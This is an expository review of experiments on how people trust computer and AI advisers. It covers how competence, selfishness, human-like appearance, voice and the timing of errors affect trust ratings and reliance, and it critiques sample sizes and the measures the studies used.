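A bad move can make a partner look incompetent or ill-intentioned. Psychologists who study how people judge one another distinguish between competence, which is how able someone seems, and warmth, which is how friendly, honest and well-meaning they seem. Kulms and Kopp wanted to know whether people judge computers the same way and whether these judgements affect trust.

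They tested this by reversing the roles in the puzzle game, so that the human advised the computer. In each round, the participant recommended one of two blocks for the computer to take. The computer took one, and the participant placed the other. A T-shaped block was worth 5 points to whoever placed it, and a U-shaped block, which was harder to fit, was worth 10.

Kulms, Mattar and Kopp first tested this with 77 people in *Can't Do or Won't Do?*. The computer placed its blocks either skilfully or at random, and either followed the participant's recommendations or mostly ignored them. Participants considered it more trustworthy when it was skilful and when it followed their recommendations. But they rated an unskilled computer that kept taking the valuable block almost as competent as the skilled ones, though it played much worse. Kulms and colleagues suggest that people saw the behaviour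 as purposeful and gave the computer credit for achieving its goal.

*A Social Cognition Perspective on Human–Computer Trust* (Kulms and Kopp, 2018) reports the larger experiment, which had 80 student participants. A competent computer always chose the placement that its program scored highest, and an incompetent one chose the lowest. An unselfish computer accepted every recommendation. A selfish one accepted only the U-shaped block, which left the participant with the T-shaped block every time, so the computer always earned more. With the incompetent computer, the pair could not reach the joint goal and earn its bonus.

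After participants had played two games, Kulms and Kopp measured their behavioural trust with a separate decision. Each participant had four tokens and chose how many to give to the computer. A token doubled in value if it was given away and otherwise kept its value. Participants believed that the computer was making the same choice at the same time, but it made no choice.

Kulms and Kopp scored this choice from 1 to 5. Participants had four tokens, so a score of 1 apparently means they gave none and a score of 4 means they gave three. The warmth and competence scores come from a questionnaire with 25 pairs of opposite adjectives, and a score of zero is the average for all participants.

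| The computer's play | Token score | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, unselfish | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.14 | 0.60 |
| Incompetent, unselfish | 2.45 | 2.15 | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Competent, selfish | 2.50 | 2.71 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Incompetent, selfish | 2.10 | 1.99 | −0.62 | −0.30 |

Incompetence or selfishness alone removed most of the trust that the competent, unselfish computer had earned. Incompetence lowered the unselfish computer's token score by 1.55, and selfishness lowered the competent computer's score by 1.50. Adding the second fault made little further difference, and selfishness had no significant effect on tokens, trustworthiness or warmth when the computer played badly.

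Bad play also made the computer seem less kind. Incompetence lowered its average warmth score by 0.94, slightly more than selfishness did (0.82). If people respond to advisers in the same way, they may take repeated bad suggestions as a sign of bad intentions even when the adviser is only incompetent. But these participants had also lost any chance of the bonus, and annoyance about that may explain part of the drop in warmth.

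As in the exploratory study, participants rated the selfish, incompetent computer as more competent than the unselfish, incompetent one (−0.30 compared with −0.61), but this time selfishness had no significant effect on competence ratings. The incompetent computer now made the worst available move instead of a random one, which may have made participants less likely to mistake it for a clever but selfish player.

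Kulms and Kopp argue that perceived warmth explains why unselfishness increased trust. Token scores averaged 0.94 higher for the unselfish computer, but after the researchers adjusted for warmth, the difference fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant. Participants also gave more tokens to the computer that played well, although perceived competence did not significantly predict how many they gave. Competent play may have increased giving by making the computer seem warmer, but the researchers did not test this.

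Participants filled in the adjective questionnaire after they had decided how many tokens to give, which weakens the argument about warmth. Someone who had just kept all four might have described the computer as cold to justify the choice. The warmth and trustworthiness scales also both ask about honesty, so a close relation between the two ratings isn't surprising.

The experiment shows what happens to trust when people watch a partner play badly or refuse their advice. It doesn't test bad suggestions, because the computer never made any. Refusing advice was only one part of the selfish behaviour, in which the computer also got more points and took the better block from the participant.

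### What giving away tokens measures

The token game gives everyone the same choice, as a test suggestion would, but giving tokens is quite different from following advice. A participant who gives away x tokens and receives y, which double in value, ends up with

(4 − x) + 2 × y

If both players give everything, each ends up with 8, and if both keep everything, each ends up with 4. Yet every token a participant gives away costs them 1, whatever the computer does, so even someone certain that the computer will give all four of its tokens makes more money by keeping their own. Giving therefore depends on generosity, fairness and a wish to reward a good partner, as well as trust. Kulms and Kopp chose the game partly because earlier research had found that people give more to partners they say they trust, but the other motives can still affect how much people give.

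A different game ties the decision more closely to trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants had 100 points and decided how many to send to an AI, which received three times that amount and then chose how much to return. Someone who sends 60 points gives the AI 180, and finishes with 130 if the AI returns 90, or with 40 if it returns nothing. Participants gain only if the AI returns more than they sent, so a self-interested person would send points only if they expected that. The researchers warned participants that the AI was trying to maximise its own points. The game measures whether people expect the AI to be fair, but someone who expects a program to share its points might still doubt its advice about where to put a block.

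An experiment with Sam shows that one of these two kinds of trust can change without the other. In *It's (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation*, Buchholz, Kulms and Kopp had 36 people play a puzzle with an unreachable target. Sam then either apologised, partly blaming a virus it had caught, or told the participant that the loss was their fault. Participants rated the apologetic Sam as much more trustworthy (3.81 compared with 2.55 out of 5), but not significantly more competent (3.12 compared with 2.90). They also tended to give it more coins in the same four-token game (an average of 3.47 compared with 2.50), but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

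Buchholz and colleagues describe the apology as successful trust repair, but acknowledge that they needed a group in which Sam accepted the blame without trying to repair trust. Without one, the study can't show whether the apology restored trust or the accusation destroyed it in the other group.

Just over half of their participants said that both players were equally responsible for the result. In a smaller preliminary study with 29 people, in which Sam said nothing, 76% said so. Participants also did not automatically hold the partner responsible for failure. A model that subtracts trust after every bad outcome would leave out the earlier step in which people decide whose mistake it was.

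### Adding a human partner

In Kulms and Kopp (2019), *More human-likeness, more trust?*, participants received good or bad advice from a computer, a virtual agent or a human. Only the quality of the advice affected how often they adopted it, but they reported more trust in questionnaires when the adviser was more human-like.

Players gave more human-like partners higher trust ratings, but human-likeness didn't affect the moves players made. A designer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a human-like partner increases trust, depending on the measure. The higher ratings also don't establish that giving a computer a face makes people trust it more, because the comparison included a human, who may account for much of the increase.

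Human-likeness didn't affect adoption, which is good evidence that it won't persuade people to make moves they can see are bad. The result is weaker evidence about advice people can't easily check, such as a diagnosis or forecast, where the adviser's appearance may matter more.

The experiment with a human partner may also have been too small to detect a modest effect of human-likeness on adoption, though it could have detected a large one. Kulms (2018), in *Trust in interdependent and task-oriented human-computer cooperation*, reports 318 participants across four experiments with the puzzle game. If three of these are the experiments with 55, 80 and 36 people, the one with a human partner had 147, or about 25 in each of its six groups.

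Measuring delegation avoids part of the difficulty with visible suggestions, because a player who hands over a decision normally can't inspect the result first. Becker, Spannagl and colleagues measured delegation in a cooperative Tetris game with 253 people (*Performance rather than reputation affects humans' trust towards an artificial agent*). They varied the agent's reputation, which participants learned about beforehand, separately from how well it played. Reputation affected trust ratings before the game began, but Becker and colleagues conclude that the agent's performance is what matters for trust.

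## Other experiments that vary an adviser's accuracy and its appearance

In the puzzle games, people thought less of a partner that made bad suggestions and adopted few of those suggestions. In *Brains or Beauty*, Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski (2017) had on-screen agents help people with a quiz. By contrast, these participants did not trust accurate agents significantly more than inaccurate ones, but they did trust attractive agents more than neutral-looking ones. If appearance does affect trust more than accuracy does, a designer could keep people trusting a bad adviser by making it attractive.

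### Attractive agents and accurate agents

Nineteen people answered four sets of 15 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. They had 40 seconds per question and could search for answers on a second screen. On six questions in each set, an agent with a face and a synthetic voice offered to tell them the answer. The agent was right five times out of six (83%) in two of the sets and three times out of six (50%) in the other two. At each level of accuracy, participants had one set with a very attractive agent and one with a neutral agent. They gained a point for each right answer, lost one for each wrong answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

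Participants rated the attractive agents higher on both trust and accuracy, while the agents' real accuracy had no significant effect on either rating. They rated the attractive agent that was right half the time as more accurate than the neutral agent that was right 83% of the time. Yuksel and colleagues conclude that attractiveness matters at least as much as reliability, and perhaps more.

However, participants had little evidence of accuracy, because the better agents gave only two more right answers per set than the worse ones. Suppose a participant starts with 8 imagined successes and 2 imagined failures, as in the Beta model. After five right suggestions and one wrong one, the participant's estimate is 13/16, or 81%. After three of each, it is 11/16, or 69%. Even someone who updates perfectly would rate the agents only about 12 percentage points apart when their accuracy differed by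 33, and ratings from 19 people could easily fail to show that gap.

Each participant also saw the same two faces, one attractive and one neutral, each paired once with accurate suggestions and once with inaccurate ones. The researchers told participants to treat the agent in each set as a new one, but people may have remembered earlier suggestions from the agent with the same face. Any such carry-over would obscure the effect of accuracy but not the effect of looks.

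Participants accepted more correct suggestions from the accurate agents and more incorrect ones from the inaccurate agents. This is weak evidence about trust, because the accurate agents offered five correct suggestions and one incorrect one per set, while the inaccurate agents offered three of each.

Yuksel and colleagues infer that people ignored good advice from the accurate, neutral agent because the agent wasn't attractive. Participants accepted significantly more correct suggestions from the accurate, attractive agent than from the two inaccurate agents, while the accurate, neutral agent did not differ significantly from the inaccurate ones. But a non-significant difference among 19 people doesn't show that they treated the agents alike. The interaction behind this argument was also borderline (p = 0.047), and it was one of 27 effects the researchers tested.

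The agents' attractiveness had no detectable effect on how many wrong suggestions participants accepted (p = 0.87), so there was no sign that an attractive face protects a bad adviser. But participants spent less time on a question when an attractive agent made the suggestion, perhaps because they checked its answers less.

Attractiveness itself may not have produced the higher ratings. The attractive voices had more varied pitch and emphasis, and listeners in a preliminary test found them more human-like than the neutral ones. When four new participants heard the voices without the faces, the researchers found no significant differences, but four people are too few to rule out an effect of voice.

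### Does a human-like adviser lose trust more slowly?

In *Almost human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments in which participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust held up better when the adviser was more human-like, which the researchers call trust resilience. The differences between advisers were larger when participants faced more uncertainty, and they largely disappeared when the advisers used human-like trust repair.

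People can lose trust in an avatar more slowly than in a computer because they trusted it less to begin with, or because its human-likeness softens the effect of bad advice. Suppose people's trust in a computer falls from 8 out of 10 to 2 after its advice gets worse, while their trust in an avatar falls from 6 to 2. The avatar has lost less trust only because it started lower. If both start at 8 and the avatar ends at 5, human-likeness has reduced the loss. This is useful if the errors are temporary, because people will still be listening when the advice improves, but it causes over-reliance if the advice stays bad.

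Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, repeated the experiment with a vocabulary task. Sixty participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they first guessed alone, then received a recommendation, judged how much they trusted it, and made a final choice. Every participant worked with four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The agents' accuracy fell in stages from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and 0%.

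Trust declined differently across the agents, but the researchers found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. This weakens the case for a buffer, though it doesn't show that the original result was due to chance. If the researchers divided the words evenly, each agent made only six recommendations at each level of accuracy, so participants had little time to notice each change. And if participants met the agents one after another, those who had watched the first agent go from perfect to useless may have expected the same of the next, which would shrink any differences between agents.

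Every adviser's accuracy declined in the same way in both experiments, so they can show whether people respond differently to an avatar and a computer with equally bad records. Measuring the effect of the bad record itself also requires a group whose adviser stays accurate, since trust may fall partly because participants get tired or become more confident in their own answers.

### Human and robotic voices

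Westby, Radke and colleagues (2023), in *Building Better Human-Agent Teams*, used a faceless adviser and varied only its voice and the quality of its clues. They split 69 people into 20 teams, each of which worked on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests during a video call. An "AI Puzzle Master" joined the call as a black screen and gave six clues over 40 minutes. Half the teams heard helpful clues, such as that the octopus curse had to do with the separation between gems, while the others heard misleading ones, such as that it had to do with the gems' sizes. Within each half, five teams heard a voice actor and five heard a text-to-speech program.

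The participants then rated their agreement with six statements about the Puzzle Master, which gave a total trust score that apparently ran from 6 to 30. Helpful clues raised the score by 15.6 points when the voice was robotic and by 12.4 points when it was human. The voice had no significant effect on trust, and the 3.3-point difference between these increases was not significant either.

That difference is in the direction we'd expect if a human voice acted as a buffer, and the experiment was too small to rule out such an effect. A rough calculation from the published standard error suggests that the human voice could have reduced the effect of clue quality by as much as 9 points or increased it by about 2. The large effect of clue quality is also partly due to the wording of the questionnaire, because a participant who agrees that the Puzzle Master "gave helpful clues" may only have noticed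 that the clues worked.

After 30 minutes, teams with helpful clues had reached 1.4 more of the puzzle's seven milestones than teams with misleading clues. By the end, the gap was 1.2 and no longer statistically significant. The voice made no significant difference at either point. Westby and colleagues report that several teams advanced quickly once they realised the clues were misleading. This suggests those teams stopped listening, but the researchers did not measure whether teams followed each clue.

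A voice can also carry information about the advice. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023), students identified ships through a simulated periscope with help from a system called SAM. SAM classified each of 96 ships as a warship or a merchant ship and gave its heading. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, which made it 50% accurate overall. The students learned the right answer after each ship.

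Some of the 93 students in the analysis saw SAM as a humanoid robot, and others saw a camera lens. Average trust ratings were the same for both (4.93). The two groups were also about equally good at accepting SAM's right advice and rejecting its wrong advice. The researchers calculated that the data for each measure were about four times as likely if appearance had no effect as if it had one. Every student received 48 wrong suggestions, so there were many chances for a human-like face to soften their effect.

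SAM's voice mattered much more. SAM spoke to some students in a monotone, to others with a pitch that rose and fell at random, and to a third group with a questioning tone on whichever part of its advice was wrong. The table gives d-prime, a standard measure of how well students separated right advice from wrong, where higher is better.

| SAM's voice | Human-likeness rating | Trust rating | Separating right from wrong advice |
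|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 0.93 | 4.55 | 2.06 |
| Random rise and fall | 1.65 | 4.90 | 2.16 |
| Questioning tone when wrong | 2.02 | 5.39 | 4.54 |

The random inflections made SAM seem more human to students than the monotone did, but did not help them use its advice better. The informative voice roughly doubled their score. This is unsurprising because the tone always revealed the error and the researchers had trained students to recognise it. Real systems often cannot detect their own errors, so a designer could not expect an improvement of this size.

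### When people never learn whether the adviser was right

An adviser's appearance might have more influence when people have no record of its accuracy. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemy or ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it was an enemy or an ally. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never found out whether they or the robot had been right.

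In the first experiment, with 135 people, a life-sized android was either physically present during the task or appeared as a projection. When it disagreed, participants changed their answers 58.3% of the time, and its physical presence made no significant difference. The second experiment, with 423 people online, compared three robots. The first had a human shape, gestures and facial expressions, and it talked about the participant's choices. The second talked in the same way but looked like a machine with a camera. The third looked like that machine but gave its opinions only as text.

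| Robot | Changed answer when it disagreed | Human-likeness (1–5) | Intelligence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human shape, talking | 67.9% | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Machine shape, talking | 68.9% | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| Machine shape, text only | 65.1% | 2.30 | 3.97 |

The two talking robots had slightly more influence than the one that used text, and the differences were statistically significant. The talking robot without a human shape had at least as much influence as the one with it, so the shape did not visibly add to a robot's influence. Each of the three robots persuaded people to change about two-thirds of the answers it disputed.

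This was a bad policy because participants' first answers were right 65% of the time, so the robot was wrong in roughly two out of three disagreements. Participants' accuracy fell to 41.3% in these cases, although the robot had told them at the start that it could make mistakes. Without feedback, they could not discover that its advice was worthless, so even the plainest robot continued to influence them.

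Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, also found no effect from making AI advisers more human-like. Participants in Japan predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered 50 questions of one type, each time seeing recommendations and explanations from three AI models that were right in 70% of cases. One group saw the models as plain AI systems, while the other saw them with photographs, names and a conversational style.

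The researchers measured how often participants switched to the answer that most of the models gave. The rates with the plain and human-like panels were 64% and 63% for income, 40% and 41% for reoffending, and 45% and 52% for dating. None of the differences was significant, but with about 30 people per group in each task, the experiment might not have detected a moderate one. The researchers also reused the plain-panel group from an earlier study and recruited the human-like group separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

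Participants' opinions of the panels also changed little. They felt more in charge of their decisions with the human-like panel in the income task and found it more useful in the dating task. These were the only significant differences among 30 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two.

### A warm chatbot that is often right or often wrong

Bailey (2025), in *Human or Machine?*, varied both the advisers' accuracy and their conversational style, whereas the drone and panel experiments did not vary accuracy. Participants had 90 seconds to name the continent, country, and city or state shown in a photograph of a street or landscape. They received one answer from an AI teammate and another from a human teammate, and usually had to choose between them. Bailey had written both teammates' answers in advance.

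The AI was right 90% of the time for half of the 44 participants and 60% for the others. The human teammate was right only 30% of the time. A plain version of the AI gave short technical answers, while a warm version called itself Pixie, sounded enthusiastic and wrote much like the human teammate. After each of 30 rounds, participants marked who had influenced them more, from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI), and rated the AI's performance. They then saw the correct answer.

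| AI's style | Influence, AI right 90% | Influence, AI right 60% | Rated performance, AI right 90% | Rated performance, AI right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.8 | 61.5 | 87.2 | 75.0 |
| Warm | 68.8 | 65.2 | 79.0 | 77.0 |

Lower accuracy reduced the plain AI's influence by about 15 points but the warm AI's by fewer than 4, a statistically significant interaction (p = 0.042). Most of the interaction comes from the accurate AI, although the pattern resembles the buffer that de Visser and colleagues describe. The warm style raised influence by 3.7 points when the AI was right 60% of the time and lowered it by 8.0 points when the AI was right 90% of the time. The warm style seems to have reduced the credit participants gave a good adviser more than it led them to excuse a poor one. With 11 people per group, neither difference was significant on its own.

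Participants in Bailey's study rated the accurate AI's performance higher when it was plain (87.2) than when it was warm (79.0), and rated the inaccurate AI nearly the same in both versions. These ratings contradict Bailey's statement that participants saw the human-like AI as performing better.

The influence scale may also have worked differently for the two styles, because the warm AI wrote like the human teammate and participants may have found it harder to say which of them had influenced a decision. Participants' final answers offer some independent evidence that accuracy made less difference with the warm AI. They answered 73% of questions correctly with the accurate plain AI and 46% with the inaccurate one, compared with 69% and 54% for the warm AI. An AI that was right 60% of the time was still twice as accurate as the human teammate, so participants who kept following it would have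 done better than those who gave up on it.

Another experiment in Bailey's thesis gave the AI emojis and again varied its accuracy. The emojis could increase trust, but their effect depended on how reliable the AI was.

Bailey, Westby and Yuksel all varied both the adviser's accuracy and its appearance, but none of them finished by giving every participant the same test suggestion. Their experiments therefore don't show whether people would accept a good but hard-to-judge suggestion more often from a human-like adviser with a bad record than from a machine-like one with the same record.

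### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement probably comes from small samples. Carter and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies published between 1996 and 2005. In those studies, adding a human-like face to a system explained only about 2% of the variation in people's opinions of it and about 2% of the variation in their behaviour. If each participant sees one version of an adviser, an experiment needs nearly 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Bailey had 44 participants, Westby 69 and Carter 93. Experiments of this size will usually miss a small effect, and will tend to overestimate it when they detect it.

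The effect of appearance also depends on whether a study measures ratings or behaviour. In the same meta-analysis, a more realistic face slightly improved people's opinions but had no corresponding effect on their behaviour. Carter and colleagues conclude that later studies also found effects mainly in ratings. Similarly, in the quiz experiment, attractiveness raised trust ratings but did not increase the number of wrong suggestions people accepted.

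People may notice an adviser's appearance more when they can compare several versions. Students who saw only one version of SAM gave the humanoid robot and the camera lens nearly the same score for human-likeness. When Carter and colleagues showed both pictures to 17 other people, those people rated the robot as far more human (16.1 compared with 9.9). Yuksel and colleagues showed every participant both an attractive and a neutral face, which may have made looks seem more important than they would to someone using a single assistant. Comparison can't be the whole explanation, since Hapsari and colleagues showed everyone four agents and still found little sign of a buffer.

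Experience with an adviser can also reduce the influence of its looks. Carter and colleagues cite a study in which novices reported more trust in robots that moved their heads like people, until they understood what the robots could do. In the quiz, participants rated each agent after only six suggestions, whereas SAM's users had seen 96. But looks don't always matter when people lack experience. Participants in the drone experiments knew almost nothing about the robot's accuracy, and its shape still made little difference.

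Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, report that simple human-like features neither made an automated agent seem human nor increased trust in it. Their result therefore can't show how people would respond to an agent that did seem human. The panel experiment is more informative on this point, because Tsuchiya and Baba ran a separate check and found that people did perceive the named, chatty advisers as having more human-like speech, intentions and emotions.

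It is important to run such checks separately because the quality of an adviser's suggestions can change how human it seems. Westby and colleagues first tested their robotic voice on 400 people, who recognised it as non-human. After the puzzle, though, participants given helpful clues rated the robotic Puzzle Master as more human, and the human-voiced one as less human, than those given unhelpful clues did. Among the teams with helpful clues, the robotic voice scored higher for human-likeness than the human one. With only this questionnaire, the researchers might have concluded that they had mixed up the recordings. They suggest that people expected a machine to have the answers and a person to struggle with a hard puzzle.

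Appearance can also affect trust by making an adviser look skilled. Carter and colleagues chose their humanoid robot by asking 50 people which of ten robots looked most competent and trustworthy. If that robot had increased trust, they couldn't have known whether people were responding to its human-likeness or its apparent competence. In the drone experiments, participants who considered the robot more intelligent deferred to it more often, and the three robots in the second experiment had similar intelligence ratings, which may be why their shapes mattered little. But participants rated the robot's intelligence after the mission, and some may have rated it highly to justify having followed it.

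Whether skill or warmth matters more may depend on the kind of adviser. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which warmth increased trust more than competence did for human-like chatbots, while competence mattered more for machine-like ones. Bailey's results fit this pattern, since accuracy greatly affected the plain AI's influence but had little effect on the warm one's.

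## Experiments that place one error, or a few, at a chosen moment

The experiments with faces and voices compared good and bad advisers over a whole session, so they can't show the effect of a single bad suggestion. Other researchers have made an adviser or robot fail once, or several times in a row, and then measured how people treated it after it was working again.

One bad suggestion does not usually reduce reliance for long. It can make people much less willing to bet on a machine that is new to them, but nearly everyone bets on it again after seeing two successes. Once people have some experience with an adviser, one error seems to matter less, and experiments have not clearly detected an effect. Several confident errors in a row do more lasting damage.

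### A single failure

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants staked $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in choosing the coin) to +5 (very confident in choosing the robot). The first video showed a failure, a failure followed at once by a success, or only a success. Everyone then saw two successes.

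The table shows how much the average score changed between the bet before the first video and the bet after it.

| What the robot did first | Change after the failure alone | Change if a success followed in the same video |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
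| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded straight away | – | +1.31 |

People who saw only a success raised the robot's score by 1.31, so failing to grip the bottle left the score about 4.7 points lower than a success would have, nearly half the range of the scale. Participants placed each bet before the robot's next attempt, so they couldn't have been reacting to how well it went. The fall reflects a lower opinion of the robot. The puzzle-game experiments could not separate that kind of change in opinion from the rejection of visibly bad moves.

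A fall this large may not be an overreaction, because participants had never seen the robot work. In the Beta model, someone might expect the robot to succeed 80% of the time but give that expectation the weight of only two attempts (1.6 successes and 0.4 failures). One real failure would then lower their estimate to 1.6/3, or 53%, barely better than the coin.

Trust recovered quickly. After two more successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, and every group's average score was above its starting level. In the Beta model, two successes make up for one failure only if the person's starting estimate was two-thirds or lower. But some participants may have disregarded the failure because they thought someone had fixed the fault. One wrote that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved".

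People who had seen a failure alone still ended with a lower average score than the others (3.88 compared with 4.58, p < 0.001). However, the others had seen three successes instead of two, so the gap doesn't show that the failure itself had a lasting effect. Violette and colleagues also conclude that a success has the same effect whether or not a failure comes just before it. They found no significant difference, but with about 30 people per group they could have missed a large one. Given the standard errors, the robot could have lost as much as 3 points by failing to grip the bottle before succeeding, compared with succeeding straight away.

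Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested how errors affect people who already have some experience with an AI. Participants read 60 questions about invented facts, each with an answer from a simulated AI and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether it was correct. The AI was right about 70% of the time and was usually more confident when it was right. After ten of these questions, different groups saw one, three, five, seven or nine wrong answers in a row, each with a stated confidence of at least 70%. The AI then behaved as before.

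| Confidently wrong answers | Change in bets (cents) | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Later gain per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

One wrong answer lowered bets by half a cent, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). This estimate is too imprecise to show that one error is harmless. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that there could have been no fall, or one as large as 1.3 cents, which is nearly as much as the estimated fall after five errors.

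Biswas and colleagues found that people change their minds about an AI too slowly, which is also evidence against the idea that one error ruins its reputation. In their experiment, 240 people chose 7,200 times in total whether to answer a question themselves or let an AI answer it. Before each of three tasks, the researchers asked how a single right or wrong answer from the AI would change participants' estimates of its accuracy. They used the replies to calculate how far each estimate should move under Bayes' rule. The estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. An estimate that should fall from 80% to 73% after an error would fall to only about 76%. However, the researchers analysed right and wrong answers together, so people may have underreacted to errors less than they did to successes.

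Even a serious failure does not always reduce reliance. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites an older experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

Averages can hide people who stop trusting an AI partner after one error. Moradinezhad and Solovey (2021), in *Investigating Trust in Interaction with Inconsistent Embodied Virtual Agents*, describe one participant, out of 35, who saw an on-screen agent make a mistake early in a quiz, on a question the participant could answer. The participant never trusted the agent again and got many later questions wrong by avoiding the answers it indicated, although it was right 80% of the time.

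### Several errors in a row

In the betting game, participants bet significantly less after the AI gave three or more confidently wrong answers. Nine errors lowered bets no more than five did, but they reduced later winnings further because participants also became worse at judging when the AI was right.

That judgement partly recovered, but the bets did not. People who had seen nine errors judged the AI correctly 72% of the time up to question 40 and 84% afterwards. Those who had seen five errors reached 90%, close to the 92% of people who had seen none, but kept betting about 1.5 cents less than that group. Someone who is right 90% of the time gains, on average, 80% of what they bet, so they would earn about 4.2 cents per question by betting 5.3 cents and 8 cents by betting the maximum. Even participants who saw no confident errors bet much less than the maximum, so the errors did not cause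 all of this caution.

Participants were betting on their own judgement, although Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI. Someone who was sure that the AI was wrong could bet 10 cents on that. Lower bets therefore show that people felt less able to tell when the AI was right, which is different from following it less. Doubting the AI's stated confidence was also reasonable after several confident errors, but it became harder to justify as participants saw dozens of further answers with more reliable confidence figures.

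*Interacting with fallible AI*, from Paderborn University, temporarily reduced the accuracy of an AI adviser. In four small experiments, 131 people sorted 216 images, either assigning shapes to one of two types or deciding whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 images before returning to 90% for the last 72.

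At the end of the phase of poor advice, participants reported less trust and more distrust than in the two earlier ratings, and the 95% credible intervals for both changes exclude zero. Neither rating changed noticeably after the advice improved. The paper's abstract wrongly states that trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse. In a press release from TRR 318, the Paderborn research centre behind the study, the psychologist Tobias Peters correctly says that trust fell and did not return to its original level.

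A moderate increase in errors did not clearly lower participants' trust ratings afterwards. They received about six wrong suggestions in the block with 75% accuracy, compared with two or three in a normal block. The researchers gave feedback only in practice trials, so participants had to notice the errors themselves and probably missed some.

Participants' performance recovered even though their trust did not. Their ability to sort the images, measured by d-prime, fell from 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 in the poor phase and then returned to 2.0. That final score was higher than their score without advice in an earlier session, so they must still have been using the advice. They also reported using it about as much at the end as at the start. The trust ratings alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of whether the poor phase reduced reliance.

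The researchers told half of the participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to use the advice. This warning did not clearly protect them from wrong suggestions, and it slightly reduced how much they gained from right ones.

### Early and late errors

An early error might damage trust more because people have little other evidence about the adviser, or a late error might because it is fresh in their minds. Freel and colleagues compared the two by showing 364 people 14 images, each with a label from an AI classifier. Participants imagined that they were looking for military security risks or for social media images that could harm children. In most groups, the classifier made exactly one error, flagging a harmless image as dangerous. The error came first, last or at a random point, and was either severe or minor, as rated by 117 other people. After the last image, participants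 rated their trust from 1 to 5.

Trust was lowest after a severe final error (2.72, compared with 3.35 after a minor final error). The effect was clearest in the military task, where people who saw a severe final error gave ratings 0.85 points lower than people who saw no error (p < 0.001). The difference in the social media task was 0.55 points and not significant. Freel and colleagues write that severe early errors also lowered trust significantly in the military task, but none of the comparisons they list shows this.

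Late errors may have lowered ratings more only because participants gave their ratings straight afterwards. People who saw the error first then saw 13 correct labels before giving theirs, so they had time to change their minds. One participant dismissed the classifier after its first label but considered it surprisingly good by the end.

The models of trust differ on whether the timing of an error matters. A Beta count gives the same estimate for 13 successes and one failure in any order, but under an error-driven rule with a constant learning rate, a late error leaves trust lower than an early one. If trust starts at 0.80 and the learning rate is 0.1, trust ends at 0.93 when the error comes first and 0.85 when it comes last. Ten more correct labels would raise these figures to 0.98 and 0.95, closing most of the gap. An experimenter could test this by adding ten correct labels after the late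 error and then asking participants to accept or reject a label that is hard to judge. Freel and colleagues measured only ratings, so their results don't show whether a late error affects what people do next.

Other studies have produced conflicting results about when errors reduce trust most. Freel and colleagues cite one in which a robot lost more trust when it failed at the end of a task than when it failed earlier. They also cite a study by Rossi and colleagues in which severe errors reduced trust more at the start. Moradinezhad and Solovey describe research on traffic information systems in which people who first received accurate information kept trusting the system as it got worse, while a poor start could keep trust low even as the information improved.

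The traffic research is compatible with quick recovery from a single early error. A long run of inaccurate information is much stronger evidence that a system is unreliable than one error is, so it takes more successes to outweigh. Drivers who give up on a traffic service may also stop checking its information and miss the improvement, whereas participants in the image experiment saw every label, whatever they thought of the classifier.

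### Which errors do the most damage

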